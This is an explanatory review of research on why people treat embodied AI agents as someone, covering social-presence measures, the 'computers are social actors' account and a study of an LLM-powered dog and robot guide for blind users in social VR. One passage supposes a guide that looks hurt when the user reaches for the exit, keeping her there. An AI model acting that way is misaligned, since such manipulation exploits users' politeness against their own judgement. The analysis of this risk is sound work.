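# When people treat embodied AI guides as companions: human-like attribution, social presence and virtual reality

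## How people come to feel that an artificial agent is someone

An embodied conversational agent is a dialogue system with a body, which may be a robot or a figure on a screen or in a headset. It can use voice, gaze, gesture and position as well as words. Developers have built such agents as tutors, companions and guides. An AI guide describes a place, answers questions about it and leads the user through it. Researchers have made one for blind people in social virtual reality (VR), where people meet through avatars that represent them. Many users name these agents, thank them and joke with them, and some report a feeling that someone is there. People were responding in similar ways by at least the 1960s, when those who typed to Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a very simple text program, reacted as though a person were answering. Researchers still disagree about why people respond this way.

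A visitor wearing a headset might ask the guide beside her in a virtual museum what the painting on the far wall shows. The guide glances up, waits a moment, then turns toward the wall and answers in a warm voice. The visitor laughs, says "thanks", and walks around the guide, not through it, to take a closer look.

### From spoken question to spoken answer

Four programs working in turn can produce that exchange. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) describes a figure named Alex that users met in a virtual café through a Meta Quest 2 headset. When the user stops speaking, a speech-to-text service transcribes the recording. The transcript goes to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to language with language. A short script then removes emojis and formatting marks from the model's written answer, because a voice cannot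 read them aloud. A text-to-speech service turns the answer into sound while an animation program moves the body, with one set of movements for waiting and another for speaking. The round trip took about two seconds, which is a long silence in conversation, since English speakers usually leave about a quarter of a second between turns.

The persona is the combination of appearance, voice and manner. The animation produces the appearance and the speech service produces the voice, while the manner comes mostly from the language model and any written instructions the developer gives it. The user meets all of this as one character, but the speech service would read any text in the same friendly tone. The language model in a chain like this receives only text, so a user's sigh or shaking voice doesn't reach it unless the developer adds a way to convey it.

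Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, sort the human-like cues in such systems into four groups. Perceptual cues include a face or a silhouette, and linguistic cues include the word "I", hedges and polite phrases. Behavioural cues include gestures and replies that fit what the user has just done, and cognitive cues include signs of reasoning or doubt. On this view, the designer supplies the cues and the user projects a mental life onto the system, so two users can meet the same Alex and form quite different ideas of it.

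### Being in a place and being with someone

The headset's contribution to this feeling is easy to confuse with the guide's. Immersion is a display's technical capacity to surround the senses and respond to the user's movements, so it can be measured with nobody wearing the headset. Spatial presence is the feeling of being in the displayed place. Co-presence is the feeling of sharing a place with someone else, and social presence is the feeling of being psychologically connected to someone who attends and responds.

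The museum visitor could have any of these without the rest. If a phone rings in her real kitchen and her attention shifts there, the headset still tracks her head and fills her view, so the immersion is intact, but she no longer feels that she is in the museum. Researchers call this a break in presence. In an empty virtual hall, she may forget the kitchen and have spatial presence without company. If she takes off the headset and her earphones play footsteps behind her chair, she could strongly sense another body in the room, even though no virtual place surrounds her and the person walking pays her no attention. If she texts the guide, she may feel that someone is following her thoughts without sensing a body nearby.

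In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, Cheng, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 24 people hold three-minute conversations with an agent they could only hear. In some conversations, the agent also made sounds of activity in the room, such as typing on a laptop. These sounds increased co-presence but made users feel that the agent was paying less attention to them. Measuring "presence" on a single scale would have obscured this difference.

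Cheng and colleagues trace the term "social presence" to Short, Williams and Christie, who used it in 1976 to compare conversations between humans by speakerphone, by video and face to face. It meant roughly how much the other person stands out in the exchange. Researchers now usually measure it with a questionnaire after the interaction. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010), a study of agents and avatars, used two such questionnaires. On one, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they felt "in the presence of another person in the room with me". The other, the Networked Minds questionnaire, covered empathy, whether the two parties noticed, attended to and understood each other, and whether each party's behavior depended on the other's.

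By the definitions above, the quoted item measures co-presence, although it belongs to a social presence scale. Arora and colleagues use "social presence" in another sense, to mean the degree to which an agent feels like a sentient being. Readers comparing two studies that report "higher social presence" may therefore want to check what participants rated in each.

Even on a well-designed questionnaire item, a rating of 6 out of 7 might mean "I had that sensation", "that is how I would describe it", or "the figure was well made". Because people give the rating afterwards, it cannot show when the feeling began or whether a two-second silence broke it. It also cannot settle what they believe, since someone can feel watched by a portrait while knowing that it is paint. People often describe their own social behaviour inaccurately too, and the best-known explanation of why an artificial agent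 feels like someone starts from that observation.

### Social rules without thinking

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford developed the "computers are social actors" account in the 1990s. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". A cue such as natural language, turn-taking or a familiar role like teacher triggers a script that the user learned with humans, and the user follows it without considering whether it fits. The evolutionary argument for this is that human brains developed when only living creatures, mostly other humans, behaved socially, so it was safe to respond to social behaviour automatically, and that brains have not changed since. Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded that the effect "applies to everyone".

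The method was to take a finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and test whether the finding still held. It often did. As von der Pütten and colleagues recount, participants liked a computer better when it complimented them, even if they knew the compliments were random, and they told it more intimate things after it had "disclosed" something about itself. They rated a computer with a female voice as more competent on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more competent on technology. Participants consistently denied treating computers socially and said that doing so would be inappropriate. Nass saw this as a reason to reject the idea that they consciously took the computer for a person.

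The standard example is a politeness experiment from 1994. A desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and displayed text praising its teaching. The students then rated the session, either on that computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to give kinder answers when the person asking is the one under review, and the ratings followed the same pattern. They were higher on the computer that had done the teaching, at 5.6 against 4.5, with ten students in each group. The result was striking because the researchers had removed the obvious prompts for treating the computer as a person. It had no face or voice, and the on-screen text called it "this computer".

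Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment at a Dutch university with the original scripts and 132 people. Answers averaged 5.7 on both the teaching computer and the other one. White lies should also make people's answers more alike. Answers on the teaching computer were more alike in 1994, but not in this repeat.

Heyselaar's explanation is that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new, since few people in the early 1990s had met a computer that behaved socially and nobody today finds a desktop surprising. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it included no new technology for comparison. If people had simply stopped being polite to computers, the score on the teaching computer should have fallen. Instead it stayed the same, and the score on the other computer rose by more than a point.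 Comparing averages across three decades and two countries is risky, but the pattern fits another possibility that Heyselaar raises, that people now assume all computers are connected and so were polite on both. The original effect may also have been partly luck, since each group had only ten people and small experiments that find large effects often exaggerate them.

Whatever the reason, the claim that everyone responds socially to every computer looks wrong. It is less clear what this means for a talking guide, which has nearly all the cues that the 1994 experimenters deliberately left out. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point in response to Heyselaar, arguing that the effect should apply to chatbots because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop. That is still an expectation rather than a result. By contrast,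 *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a task that measures small considerate choices between people for use with robots, and found that participants were not considerate toward robots in the way they are toward humans. This counts against the claim that people respond to machines "just like real life", but they may still respond socially to a lesser degree.

*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes how some researchers have revised this account. In their version, people who spend a lot of time with talking machines develop separate "human-media" scripts, which gradually replace the ones they learned from dealing with people. An experienced user who orders a voice assistant around without saying please may then be acting as automatically as the polite students of 1994, but out of a different habit.

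### Why some people see more of a person than others

The social-actors account explains little about differences between users, because it began as a claim about everyone. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) set out to explain variation in anthropomorphism, which it defines as the tendency to ascribe human characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents. It identifies three factors. The cognitive factor is that people know a great deal about being human and not much about being anything else, so they reason about an unfamiliar agent from the knowledge that comes to mind most easily. The other two are motives: the wish to understand and predict what the agent will do, which psychologists call effectance, and the wish for company.

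*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) applies the three factors to robots. A humanlike shape, a voice, gestures, and even the impression that the robot belongs to the user's own group all bring knowledge of humans to mind. Anxiety about what the robot will do next and a strong need to predict it strengthen the user's wish to understand it. The title distinguishes humanlikeness, which a designer builds into a machine, from anthropomorphism, which is an inference the user makes. People often confuse the two, but a user who is inclined to anthropomorphize can do so strongly even with a plain machine.

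The two explanations differ in their predictions for particular users, at least if one takes the social-actors account in its original, universal form. The three-factor theory's entries for the new and the experienced user are inferred from its factors.

| User | Computers are social actors | Three-factor theory |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Responds like anyone else, because the cues do the work | Sees more of a person in the agent, because the wish for company is stronger |
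| New | Responds socially from the first exchange | Falls back on knowledge of humans for lack of any other, and reads intentions into replies that are hard to predict |
| Experienced | Still responds socially; practice and technical knowledge change nothing | Sees less of a person once the agent's workings are familiar, unless loneliness pulls the other way |

Experienced users are the hardest case for Nass and his colleagues to explain. They stressed that their participants used computers daily and that many could program. But Heyselaar points out that daily use in the early 1990s meant e-mail and word processing, so those students had almost no experience of computers that behaved socially. The three-factor theory accounts for experienced users better, although language models complicate its prediction too. A thermostat becomes predictable within a week, but a user may need some way to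 make sense of a language model for years, because it can answer the same question differently each time.

The prediction about loneliness matters most for companionship, and researchers have since tested it on people who used a chatbot for three weeks. It has also drawn commercial interest. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) uses the theory to argue that people who lack social connection are more likely to see social qualities in a virtual human, and it tracks intention to buy as the outcome.

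The two accounts are at least partly compatible because they explain different things. Nass explained conduct in people who denied that any belief lay behind it, while Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo explained what people ascribe to an agent. A user could easily thank a guide out of habit without ascribing anything to it.

### Does it matter whether a human is behind the figure?

Neither explanation gives much weight to the fact that users normally know no human is controlling the guide. The social psychologist Jim Blascovich put that fact at the centre of his threshold model. Researchers in this field call a figure an avatar if a person controls it and an agent if a program does. In the model, the user's sense of taking part in a meaningful exchange depends on how far she believes that a human controls the figure and how realistically it behaves. She responds socially when the combined effect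 of the two reaches a threshold, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If she thinks a friend controls the figure, she will respond socially even to a crude cartoon, but if she knows that a program controls it, it has to behave very convincingly before she responds that way.

According to the social-actors account, people should respond to an animated figure in the same way whether they believe a person or a program controls it. Von der Pütten and colleagues tested this account against the threshold model. Eighty-three adults from Los Angeles sat in front of a screen and answered three personal questions from an animated woman, the last about the biggest disappointment of their lives. The same program controlled the figure for everyone, but the experimenters told half of the participants that it copied the movements of another participant in the next room. They told the other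 half the truth. For some people the figure nodded as they spoke, and for others it only blinked, breathed and shifted its posture. The threshold model predicts a weaker social response only in the group who knew that they faced a program and got no nods.

Believing that the figure was a program changed only one of about twenty outcomes, about as many as one would expect by chance. People who knew it was a program felt slightly more scared or ashamed. Nodding changed three outcomes. People who got nods felt more mutual awareness and spoke almost twice as much, 226 words on average against 119. They also judged the figure weaker and more naive, perhaps because it nodded at everything. Their ratings of rapport did not change, so the word count detected a response that much of the questionnaire did not.

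This is decent evidence that behaviour matters but weaker evidence that belief does not, because with about twenty people in each of the four groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of belief. Earlier experiments that von der Pütten and colleagues review are also mixed. In one, people kept a normal human distance from a virtual agent only if its eyes followed them, which points to behaviour. In another, people showed the usual drop in performance on an unfamiliar task when an avatar watched them, but not when an agent did. Belief in a human may matter most when users expect to be judged, since only a watcher that can form an opinion can judge them.

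Blascovich and Beall (2010), in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, present a later version with four factors, including theory of mind, communicative realism and the level of the behavioural system involved, which lets the threshold differ between responses. Stepping around a figure is nearly a reflex and takes little to trigger, whereas acting on its advice about a marriage should take much more. Theory of mind also suits present agents better than human control does, because a user can be certain that nobody is operating the guide and still wonder whether it understands her. The agent in the 2010 experiment had five recorded sentences. A language model that follows a conversation for an hour communicates far more realistically than anything these researchers could test.

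### Habit, play, presence and belief

The museum visitor who said "thanks" and walked around the figure may have thanked it out of polite habit. She says the word dozens of times a day without deciding to, and if asked, she would say that a program has no use for it. The social-actors account was developed to explain cases like this, and a habit is almost no evidence of what she thinks the guide is.

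She may also be playing. People talk to puppets and game characters knowing what they are, and the fun depends partly on keeping up the pretence. Experimenters sometimes explicitly ask for this. In the café study, participants had to treat Alex as a childhood friend who had travelled to India to see them, so the script called for warm remarks. Warmth would be better evidence that users feel the agent is someone if it continued after the game ended or appeared in users who had no script.

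Walking around the figure looks more like felt presence, a sensation she can have without believing that anyone is there. The distance she keeps and her presence ratings are fair evidence of that sensation, but they don't show belief. Belief in a mind is the judgement that the guide really has feelings or intentions of its own. To test for it, a researcher would have to ask her plainly, away from the guide and outside any game. Better still, the researcher could see whether she acts on the belief at her own expense, for instance by giving up part of her fee to stop the experimenter from deleting the guide. None of the experiments above went that far. They show that people respond to agents and sometimes feel accompanied by them, but a claim that users *believe* an agent is someone needs separate evidence.

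None of this amounts to attachment, which is a lasting bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular other and is distressed by its loss. A three-minute conversation cannot show such a bond. A visitor who enjoys her guide but would be equally happy with a different one tomorrow is not attached to it. Dependence is reliance that the person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other people or activities. It can occur without affection, and heavy use alone does not establish it. Someone who uses a guide every day to get around, and sees more of her friends as a result, relies on it without being dependent. Manipulation is influence that exploits feelings or weaknesses and bypasses the person's judgement. It concerns how the agent, or the company behind it, treats the user, and it does not require her to believe that the agent has a mind. A guide that looks hurt when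 she reaches for the exit button could keep her there simply because she is used to being polite.

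## An AI guide for blind people in social virtual reality

Unlike the museum visitor, who could see the painting and only wanted to know more about it, a blind visitor would need the guide to tell her that the painting was there, who else was in the room and how to reach them. The big social VR platforms had no features for this when researchers at Cornell University began working on the problem. Earlier work had mostly attached sounds or vibrations to objects and movements. That helps in a simple single-player game, but in a crowded room the sounds overlap and compete with the conversation the user came for.

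On the street, a blind person can hold a sighted person's elbow and walk slightly behind. Collins, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *The Guide Has Your Back*, recreated this arrangement in VR. Sixteen blind or low-vision people explored three virtual parks with a researcher who joined remotely as their guide. They could hold her avatar and move with it, ask what was around them, or send her to fetch things. She had instructions to answer and obey but never to take the lead.

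Nine people treated the guide as a tool. More than 90% of their requests were purely practical, and they asked her nothing about herself. Five treated her as a companion and called her by her name. One of them, John (all names are pseudonyms), asked whether she had ever done an Easter scavenger hunt, and later urged her to join a group of dancing figures. Four people, two of whom also saw her as a tool, felt she got in the way of their independence. Ryan said that "guiding implies dependence". Noah thought an AI guide would solve this, because using one would be like using a screen reader instead of asking somebody to read the screen aloud.

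Human guides are also not always available when a user wants one. *An AI Guide to Enhance Accessibility of Social Virtual Reality* (Collins, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents an AI guide with six personas: a human, a guide dog, a white cane, a robot, a bird on the user's shoulder, and an invisible assistant for people who prefer to keep their disability private. Several blind people tried the guide at demonstrations, but the first formal study came two years later.

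### Two parks, alone and in company

For *Understanding the Use of a Large Language Model-Powered Guide*, Collins, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people aged 22 to 75 through a San Francisco organisation for the blind. Eight were blind and eight had low vision. Each attended one 90-minute session with a Meta Quest 2 headset.

Participants pressed a button on the controller to talk to the guide. The guide ran on much the same chain of programs as Alex in the virtual café, but its language model, GPT-4, also received screenshots of the park. The model sorted each request into one of five types. If someone asked for a description, the model wrote one for the guide to speak. If someone asked to go to the fountain, the model only identified the fountain, and ordinary game software walked the guide there while the participant held on to it.

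After a tutorial with the human persona, everyone met the dog and the robot, both named "Giddy". The dog was a German shepherd in a bright red harness that panted and walked at the user's left side. It had a feminine voice, and it used slang and jokes because the researchers had told the model to be a "very friendly, excited companion". The robot was a silver, human-shaped figure that creaked as it followed the user and spoke formally in a masculine voice.

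In each of two parks, participants first explored for up to ten minutes with only the guide. They then had up to fifteen minutes to show the same park to two visitors and lead them to at least two landmarks. The visitors were confederates, members of the research team who posed as sighted participants in another study and pretended to know nothing about the guide. The guide was a dog in one park and a robot in the other, and half of the participants had the robot first. A half-hour interview followed.

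The guide was useful but unreliable. All 16 participants could describe the parks accurately to their visitors, and ten led them to at least two landmarks. However, the guide responded correctly to only 301 of 476 queries (63.2%), partly because it misheard accents and participants cut some questions short. The 13 people who used it for the tasks gave it 4.1 out of 5 for enjoyment and 3.2 for ease of use.

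The researchers also sorted the queries by tone and found that 74.6% were plain commands, 15.8% were polite and 9.6% were friendly. Polite queries included words like "please" or "thank you", and in friendly ones the participant greeted the guide or used its name or a nickname. These percentages cover the whole session but exclude participants' remarks to other people about the guide, which contained much of the fun.

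### A hungry dog on strike

When they were alone with the guide, participants gave it orders and called it "guide" or "assistant". A few were polite when they first met it, and again after it failed, as if to coax it into behaving, but this soon wore off. Once the confederates arrived, Collins and colleagues judged that 12 of the 16 participants became friendlier to the guide. Nine people called it Giddy in company, while only two did so when alone. The researchers counted six people who invented nicknames, but the nicknames they list (Prince, Rufus, Jerry, Gabby, Robey and Diego) come from five people, since Jamal had one for each persona. Ten began to play along with the guide's appearance, for example by saying "my dog" instead of "guide".

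Seven people used this make-believe to explain away the guide's mistakes. Maritza, a 75-year-old who has used a guide dog in daily life, told the dog persona to take the group to a gazebo, but nothing happened. "My dog went to sleep," she told the confederates, laughing. One asked whether they should wake him. Maritza repeated the command, which failed again, and explained, "I forgot to feed her. She is hungry and on strike." The confederate offered sympathy.

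The joke about the unfed dog helped Maritza out of an awkward situation. She was hosting two strangers, and her guide would not move. Blaming herself would have made her look incompetent, and blaming the software would have turned the tour into a technical complaint. With the joke, she blamed no one and gave the visitors something to say while she tried again. Aiden used the same kind of pretense to cover his own mistake. When he accidentally let go of the guide and it walked off without him, he told the confederates that the harness had slipped out of his hand.

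Families use real dogs in a similar way. The linguist Deborah Tannen recorded two families at home and found that they spoke to their dogs, about them and in their voices to soften an argument or criticise someone indirectly, according to Faunalytics' *Talking To and Through*. A dog may also be an unusually good character to blame. In the experiments in *Good Dog*, people attributed a dog's playing to its nature but its biting to the situation, and the more they felt the dog had an excuse, the more they favoured forgiving it. This could help explain why participants made up stories to explain the dog's errors but mostly dismissed the robot's or claimed it wasn't listening.

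Collins and colleagues count this as an advantage of giving the guide a personality, and suggest that a well-liked dog could make beginners more patient while they learn. That seems right when the guide merely stands still. The argument is weaker when the guide gives wrong answers, because a blind user often has no independent way to catch them, and patience is then the wrong response. The problem has continued since GPT-4. *RAVEN* (2025), a later system that lets blind users ask about a virtual scene and change it by request, was tested by eight blind or low-vision people, and its developers still list reliability and trust among the main difficulties. But people would have less to excuse if a guide seldom failed, so this kind of role-play may partly be a product of 2023 technology.

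### Did the company make people friendlier?

The paper identifies who said "Giddy" in each setting. Nine people said it in company, including both of those who said it when alone. So seven people used the name only in company, and nobody used it only when alone. If the setting made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 64 times. Something about the tours changed how people spoke, but the tours differed from the solo explorations in more than the presence of an audience.

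The solo task always came first, so participants had already spent about ten minutes with the guide when the visitors arrived, and may simply have loosened up with practice. The recordings could settle this, because everyone did both tasks twice. Friendliness that came from practice should carry over into the second solo exploration, which followed the first tour, whereas friendliness that came from having an audience should drop when the confederates leave and rise again when they return. Collins and colleagues do not split their tone counts by task, but the use of the name already suggests that the audience matters. Only two people ever used it alone, even though one of each participant's two solo explorations followed a tour. However, the second round also introduced a new persona, so people may have been starting again with a stranger.

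The tours could also last 50% longer than the solo explorations, which gives people more chances to use a name at least once. Counting names per remark, instead of the people who ever used one, would correct for this.

The confederates' remarks are harder to discount. Their guidelines listed the guide as a topic to bring up, and in several published exchanges they introduced the friendly framing themselves. One asked Len about the robot, "Does he have a name or anything?" Len said he didn't think so, but that in his head he called him Jerry. After Len praised "the goodest dog", a confederate asked "He's a good boy?" and Len agreed. Aiden told his story about the harness in reply to a confederate who asked whether his dog had just left without him. The confederates were being friendly to strangers who seemed charmed by the guide. Maritza's joke is better evidence because she brought up the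 sleeping dog herself.

Researchers could go through the transcripts and mark who first introduced each name, pronoun and joke. If most came from the participants, the prompting would matter less. A firmer test would be to run some sessions in which the confederates never mention the guide. Len's answer shows why even that might not be conclusive. He may already have been calling the robot Jerry privately, or he may have thought of the name on the spot because someone had asked.

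In a group, using the guide's name also shows other people who is being addressed. The visitors could hear participants talking to the guide, so a "Giddy" at the start of a command made clear that it was meant for the guide. By the study's definition, the name alone made such a command friendly. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that long waits for an answer may also have led people to call out a name to get the guide's attention. Counting names that open a command separately from remarks with no practical purpose, such as praise, would give a better measure of warmth. Len wanted a button that lets only the guide hear him, and an experiment could give one to people in company. If they stopped being friendly to the guide once nobody could overhear them, their friendliness was meant for the people listening.

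There is some reason to expect that result, because participants also embellished things other than the guide. Len made up a name for the park, Sara invented relationships between the figures in it, and Yuki told his visitors that people came to the dance floor to do aerobics. The researchers had asked them to host a tour, and hosts are expected to entertain. One could check whether the people who made up the most about the park also joked the most about the guide. It would also help to have participants spend time with the confederates without giving them a tour.

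Four of the six nicknames were for the dog, and role-play was most common with it, but its appearance may not be the reason. The dog's replies averaged 185 words, compared with 91 for the robot's. The dog also made jokes, sounded different and walked beside the user instead of behind. Any of these differences could have encouraged banter, whatever the guide looked like. Because every dog had the same voice and manner, reanalysing the data cannot fully separate their effects from those of its appearance, though researchers could check whether the dog's longer replies drew more banter than its shorter ones. Separating the effects properly would require an experiment that gave the dog the robot's voice and short replies, and the robot the dog's voice and longer replies.

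Three of the people in these counts, Li, Yadriel and Jiwoo, relied on their remaining sight and did not use the guide for the tasks. Collins and colleagues exclude them from the ratings but include them in the social findings. Jiwoo is one of the nine who said "Giddy" in company, Yadriel named the dog Diego, and Li joked to excuse mistakes. They had little reason to speak to the guide when alone, so their silence then doesn't show that they were unfriendly toward it. The pattern holds without them. At least nine of the remaining 13 became friendlier around others, and six people rather than seven used the name only in company. The three did not need the guide but still found it worth talking about, which hints that people were friendlier in company more because the guide gave them something to talk about than because they worked with it.

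People who choose to do without a guide in one place may still want one in another. Li said that he would want one in a bigger or busier park. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots*, describes the same flexibility in a real museum, where blind visitors kept switching between following a robot and finding their own way.

For a study of this size, there is fairly good evidence that people acted more companionably towards the guide in front of others, but only weak evidence that they felt more companionship. None of the rating statements asked whether the guide seemed like company, and we might expect people who felt close to it to show some warmth in private as well. The result also fits poorly with the simple form of the social-actors account. The guide had the same voice, name and body when no one else was there, so if those cues were enough to trigger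 social habits, participants should have been about as friendly when alone with it.

### How the human guide compares

In the human-guide study, the five people who befriended the guide had no other visitors to entertain, since the only other figures in the parks were computer-controlled and did not respond. But the guide was a person who could enjoy John's question about Easter, so he had an audience even in an otherwise empty park. Participants alone with the AI guide had nobody to amuse and mostly didn't try to be amusing.

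Comparing the two studies' percentages would be misleading because they measure different behaviour. About a quarter of the queries to the AI guide were polite or friendly, and the 2023 figures for people who saw the human guide as a companion ranged from 20% to 55%. But the 2023 figures also included apologies and signs of uncertainty, and "friendly" then meant a pleasant or humorous statement, whereas in the AI guide study it meant the use of a name. The researchers found no apologies or deference in the queries to the AI guide, so they dropped both categories. People do not seem to have felt that they owed the AI guide anything, which was part of its appeal for Noah and Ryan, who disliked being a burden on a sighted helper.

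Users also expected different things from the two guides. They wanted the human to warn them about obstacles in advance, but turned to the AI after something had gone wrong, for instance to get back to a familiar spot. They asked the human about the VR controls and asked the AI what a gazebo was. Collins and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants in both studies formed emotional connections with their guides. That is a fair description of the five companions of 2023, but for the AI guide the conclusion rests largely on role-play in front of confederates.

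### Icebreakers and unwanted attention

The confederates petted the virtual dog, and Collins and colleagues compare this to the social benefits that guide dog handlers report. Studies of real dogs have found such benefits. *Dogs in the Workplace* reviews an experiment in which fewer than 5% of strangers spoke to a woman when she was alone, but over 30% did when she had a Labrador with her. A teddy bear, a potted plant and a Rottweiler made no difference. *Many Pros and a Little Cons* (Glintborg, Trettvik and colleagues, 2025) cites a British telephone survey in which 21% of respondents said that people being friendlier was one of the main benefits of a guide dog.

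Handlers do not always welcome the attention their dogs attract. Of the 21 guide dog owners interviewed for *An Aid with Soul*, 12 talked about their social lives. Most mentioned gains, usually more contact with people, but three had bad experiences, such as too much attention or friends who rejected the dog. A parent who handles an assistance dog complained in *Interactions between the Public and Assistance Dog Handlers and Trainers* that people engage with the dog "almost as if we are invisible".

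It is still unknown whether a virtual dog helps start conversations with strangers, because the people who petted it worked for the study and had the guide on their list of topics to discuss. Real users of social VR might ignore the dog, as the strangers ignored the teddy bear and the Rottweiler, or they might crowd around it. Researchers could test this by sending users into a public virtual world with a dog, a robot or no visible guide, and counting how many people come up to talk and whom they talk to.

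Nine of the 13 participants who used the guide felt comfortable with it in front of others. Aiden said it would be no different from explaining a guide dog or a cane, which he was used to doing. The other four were uncomfortable, mainly because the guide was visible to everyone. Others can tell from a guide dog's harness that the user is blind, which the user could otherwise keep private in VR. Len said that the guide "kind of blows away the anonymity of the virtual world", and he wanted an "introvert" setting in which only he could see and hear it. Len had also named the robot Jerry and praised the dog, so someone who jokes happily about a guide in company may still prefer that nobody knew about it. Niya found it awkward that the guide stayed nearby when she wasn't using it. Sara thought the petting made the dog less awkward, but she was still uneasy.

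Participants in the 2023 study had been just as divided. Owen called an invisible guide "the ultimate experience", and he and three others liked the idea of a parrot on the shoulder, which other users would probably take for part of the costume. Nora wanted others to see the guide, because people know to help her when her white cane is out. John thought visible guides would reassure newly blind users that they were not the only blind people there. In 2024, Collins and colleagues designed the invisible persona for users who wanted privacy. The 2026 study tested only the human, the dog and the robot, so participants who disliked being seen with a guide could not try the invisible one.

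Users could make a virtual guide dog disappear when they don't want it, which handlers can't do with a real one. A user might want the dog among friends but only a voice at a work event. Others may not want a character at all. *VRSight* (Killough, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses AI to recognise what is in a virtual scene and conveys it through tones and spatial sound.

### Should designers encourage a bond?

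The 2026 study's design advice under the heading "Foster Emotional Connections" is modest. A guide should respond when users play along, so a dog might fetch a ball or react to petting, which Sara had found lacking. One session is reasonable evidence for advice this limited. People did play, some without prompting, and nine of the 13 users agreed that the guide was an enjoyable part of the visit. Jamal thought an assistive tool didn't have to be enjoyable, but he could still ignore the playful features.

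The study gives little evidence that participants became emotionally attached to the guide. They spent at most about 25 minutes with each persona, and the guide had no memory of the conversation. When Len said "Let's go smell the flowers" about a patch the guide had just mentioned, it therefore described the nearest ones. Halfway through, the researchers switched each participant from the dog to the robot or from the robot to the dog. This gave them a small chance to see signs of a bond, such as reluctance to give up the first guide or a request to have it back, but Collins and colleagues report neither. Some participants found the dog "cuter" or more empowering, which shows a preference rather than attachment.

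Guide dogs show what attachment looks like when it does develop. The six Danish owners whom Glintborg and colleagues interviewed had lived with their dogs for between 15 months and four years, and all had formed a close bond, including one who had always been a cat person and never expected to want a dog. Most owners grieve when the partnership ends, some as they would for a close friend or relative. Even so, in the British survey only 28% named companionship among the main benefits, while 81% named easier mobility. For *Towards Robotic Companions*, Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 handlers and five trainers to learn what a robot guide dog should copy. They found that handlers keep adjusting how they and the dog work together. This kind of bond grows out of many reliable walks, and a guide that gets more than a third of its queries wrong is not yet reliable enough for that.

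Another reason for caution, which does not apply to most companion apps, is that a blind user who tires of a chatty guide and switches it off also loses the description of the room. Teo felt that the guide was "necessary" to experience VR. If the guide's help comes only with its friendliness, people like Ryan, who resent depending on anyone, have to accept a relationship to get help finding the fountain. A separate personality setting would let Maritza keep her dog and let others turn down the friendliness without losing the descriptions or the navigation.

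Collins and colleagues call for a longer study, mainly to see how users learn to ask better questions. The same study could test for attachment if participants took the guide home for some weeks, chose its persona and used it alone and with friends. Early signs would be that participants grew warmer towards the guide in private and kept returning to the same persona when others worked equally well. The researchers would also need to ask how participants felt when that persona was temporarily unavailable, and whether they spent more or less time with other people.

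## What a headset adds: comparisons with text, screens and augmented reality

Everyone who toured the virtual parks with Giddy the dog wore a headset, so that study cannot show how much the headset contributed to their friendliness. Measuring this requires a comparison in which some people meet an agent through a headset and others meet the same agent another way, such as on a laptop screen.

There are good reasons to expect a guide to seem more present in a headset than on a laptop. On a laptop, the guide is a few centimetres tall and confined to the screen. A headset can show it at life size, with a slightly different picture for each eye, so that it seems to stand two metres away. Because the headset tracks the user's head, the guide keeps its place when she leans to one side, and the software can make it meet her eyes or, less helpfully, stand too close. None of this improves the guide's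 answers, though, and because spatial and social presence can vary independently, the claim that immersion amplifies social presence needs its own evidence.

### A health coach in a living room and in a chat window

Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, compared a talking figure in a headset with a text chatbot. They randomly assigned 60 people, mostly young adults. Forty put on a Meta Quest Pro and saw a health coach sitting in a cosy living room. The coach spoke answers written by GPT-4, its eyes followed the participant, and its lips moved roughly in time with its words. The other 20 typed to a coach in OpenAI's chat window. This coach had the same instructions but no voice, and its only image was an icon showing food.

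Each participant had two conversations of about five minutes, one to get to know the coach and one about nutrition and health. Afterwards they rated statements about presence from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The headset group scored higher on all three kinds of presence. The raw differences are hard to compare because answers varied more on some scales than on others, but dividing each difference by the typical spread of answers makes them comparable.

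For spatial presence, the averages were 3.57 in the headset and 2.35 in text, a difference of 1.22. The standard deviations, which measure the spread within each group, were 0.76 and 0.68. The combined standard deviation is the square root of the average of their squares, weighted by each group's size minus one: √[(39 × 0.76² + 19 × 0.68²) / 58] ≈ 0.73. The standardised difference is 1.22 / 0.73, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives the other two rows.

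| Scale | Text | Headset | Difference | Combined spread | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial presence | 2.35 | 3.57 | 1.22 | 0.73 | 1.7 |
| Co-presence | 2.58 | 3.49 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Social presence | 2.81 | 3.16 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average headset user felt more present in the place than about 95% of text users, but more connected to the coach than only about 71% of them. The headset raised the average connection rating from just below the midpoint of the original scale to just above it. Because the groups were so small, the true standardised difference in social presence could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 1.1.

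The social presence scale was also the least consistent of the three, and noisy scales make differences look smaller. But the usual correction raises the difference only from 0.6 to about 0.7, so noise does not explain why felt connection increased so much less than the sense of place. Scores on the other two scales probably rose so much partly because a chat window has no place to be in, so people who have just been typing will almost always give a low score when asked whether they shared a place with the coach. Social presence, which showed the smallest gain, is the fairest of the three comparisons because it does not require a shared place.

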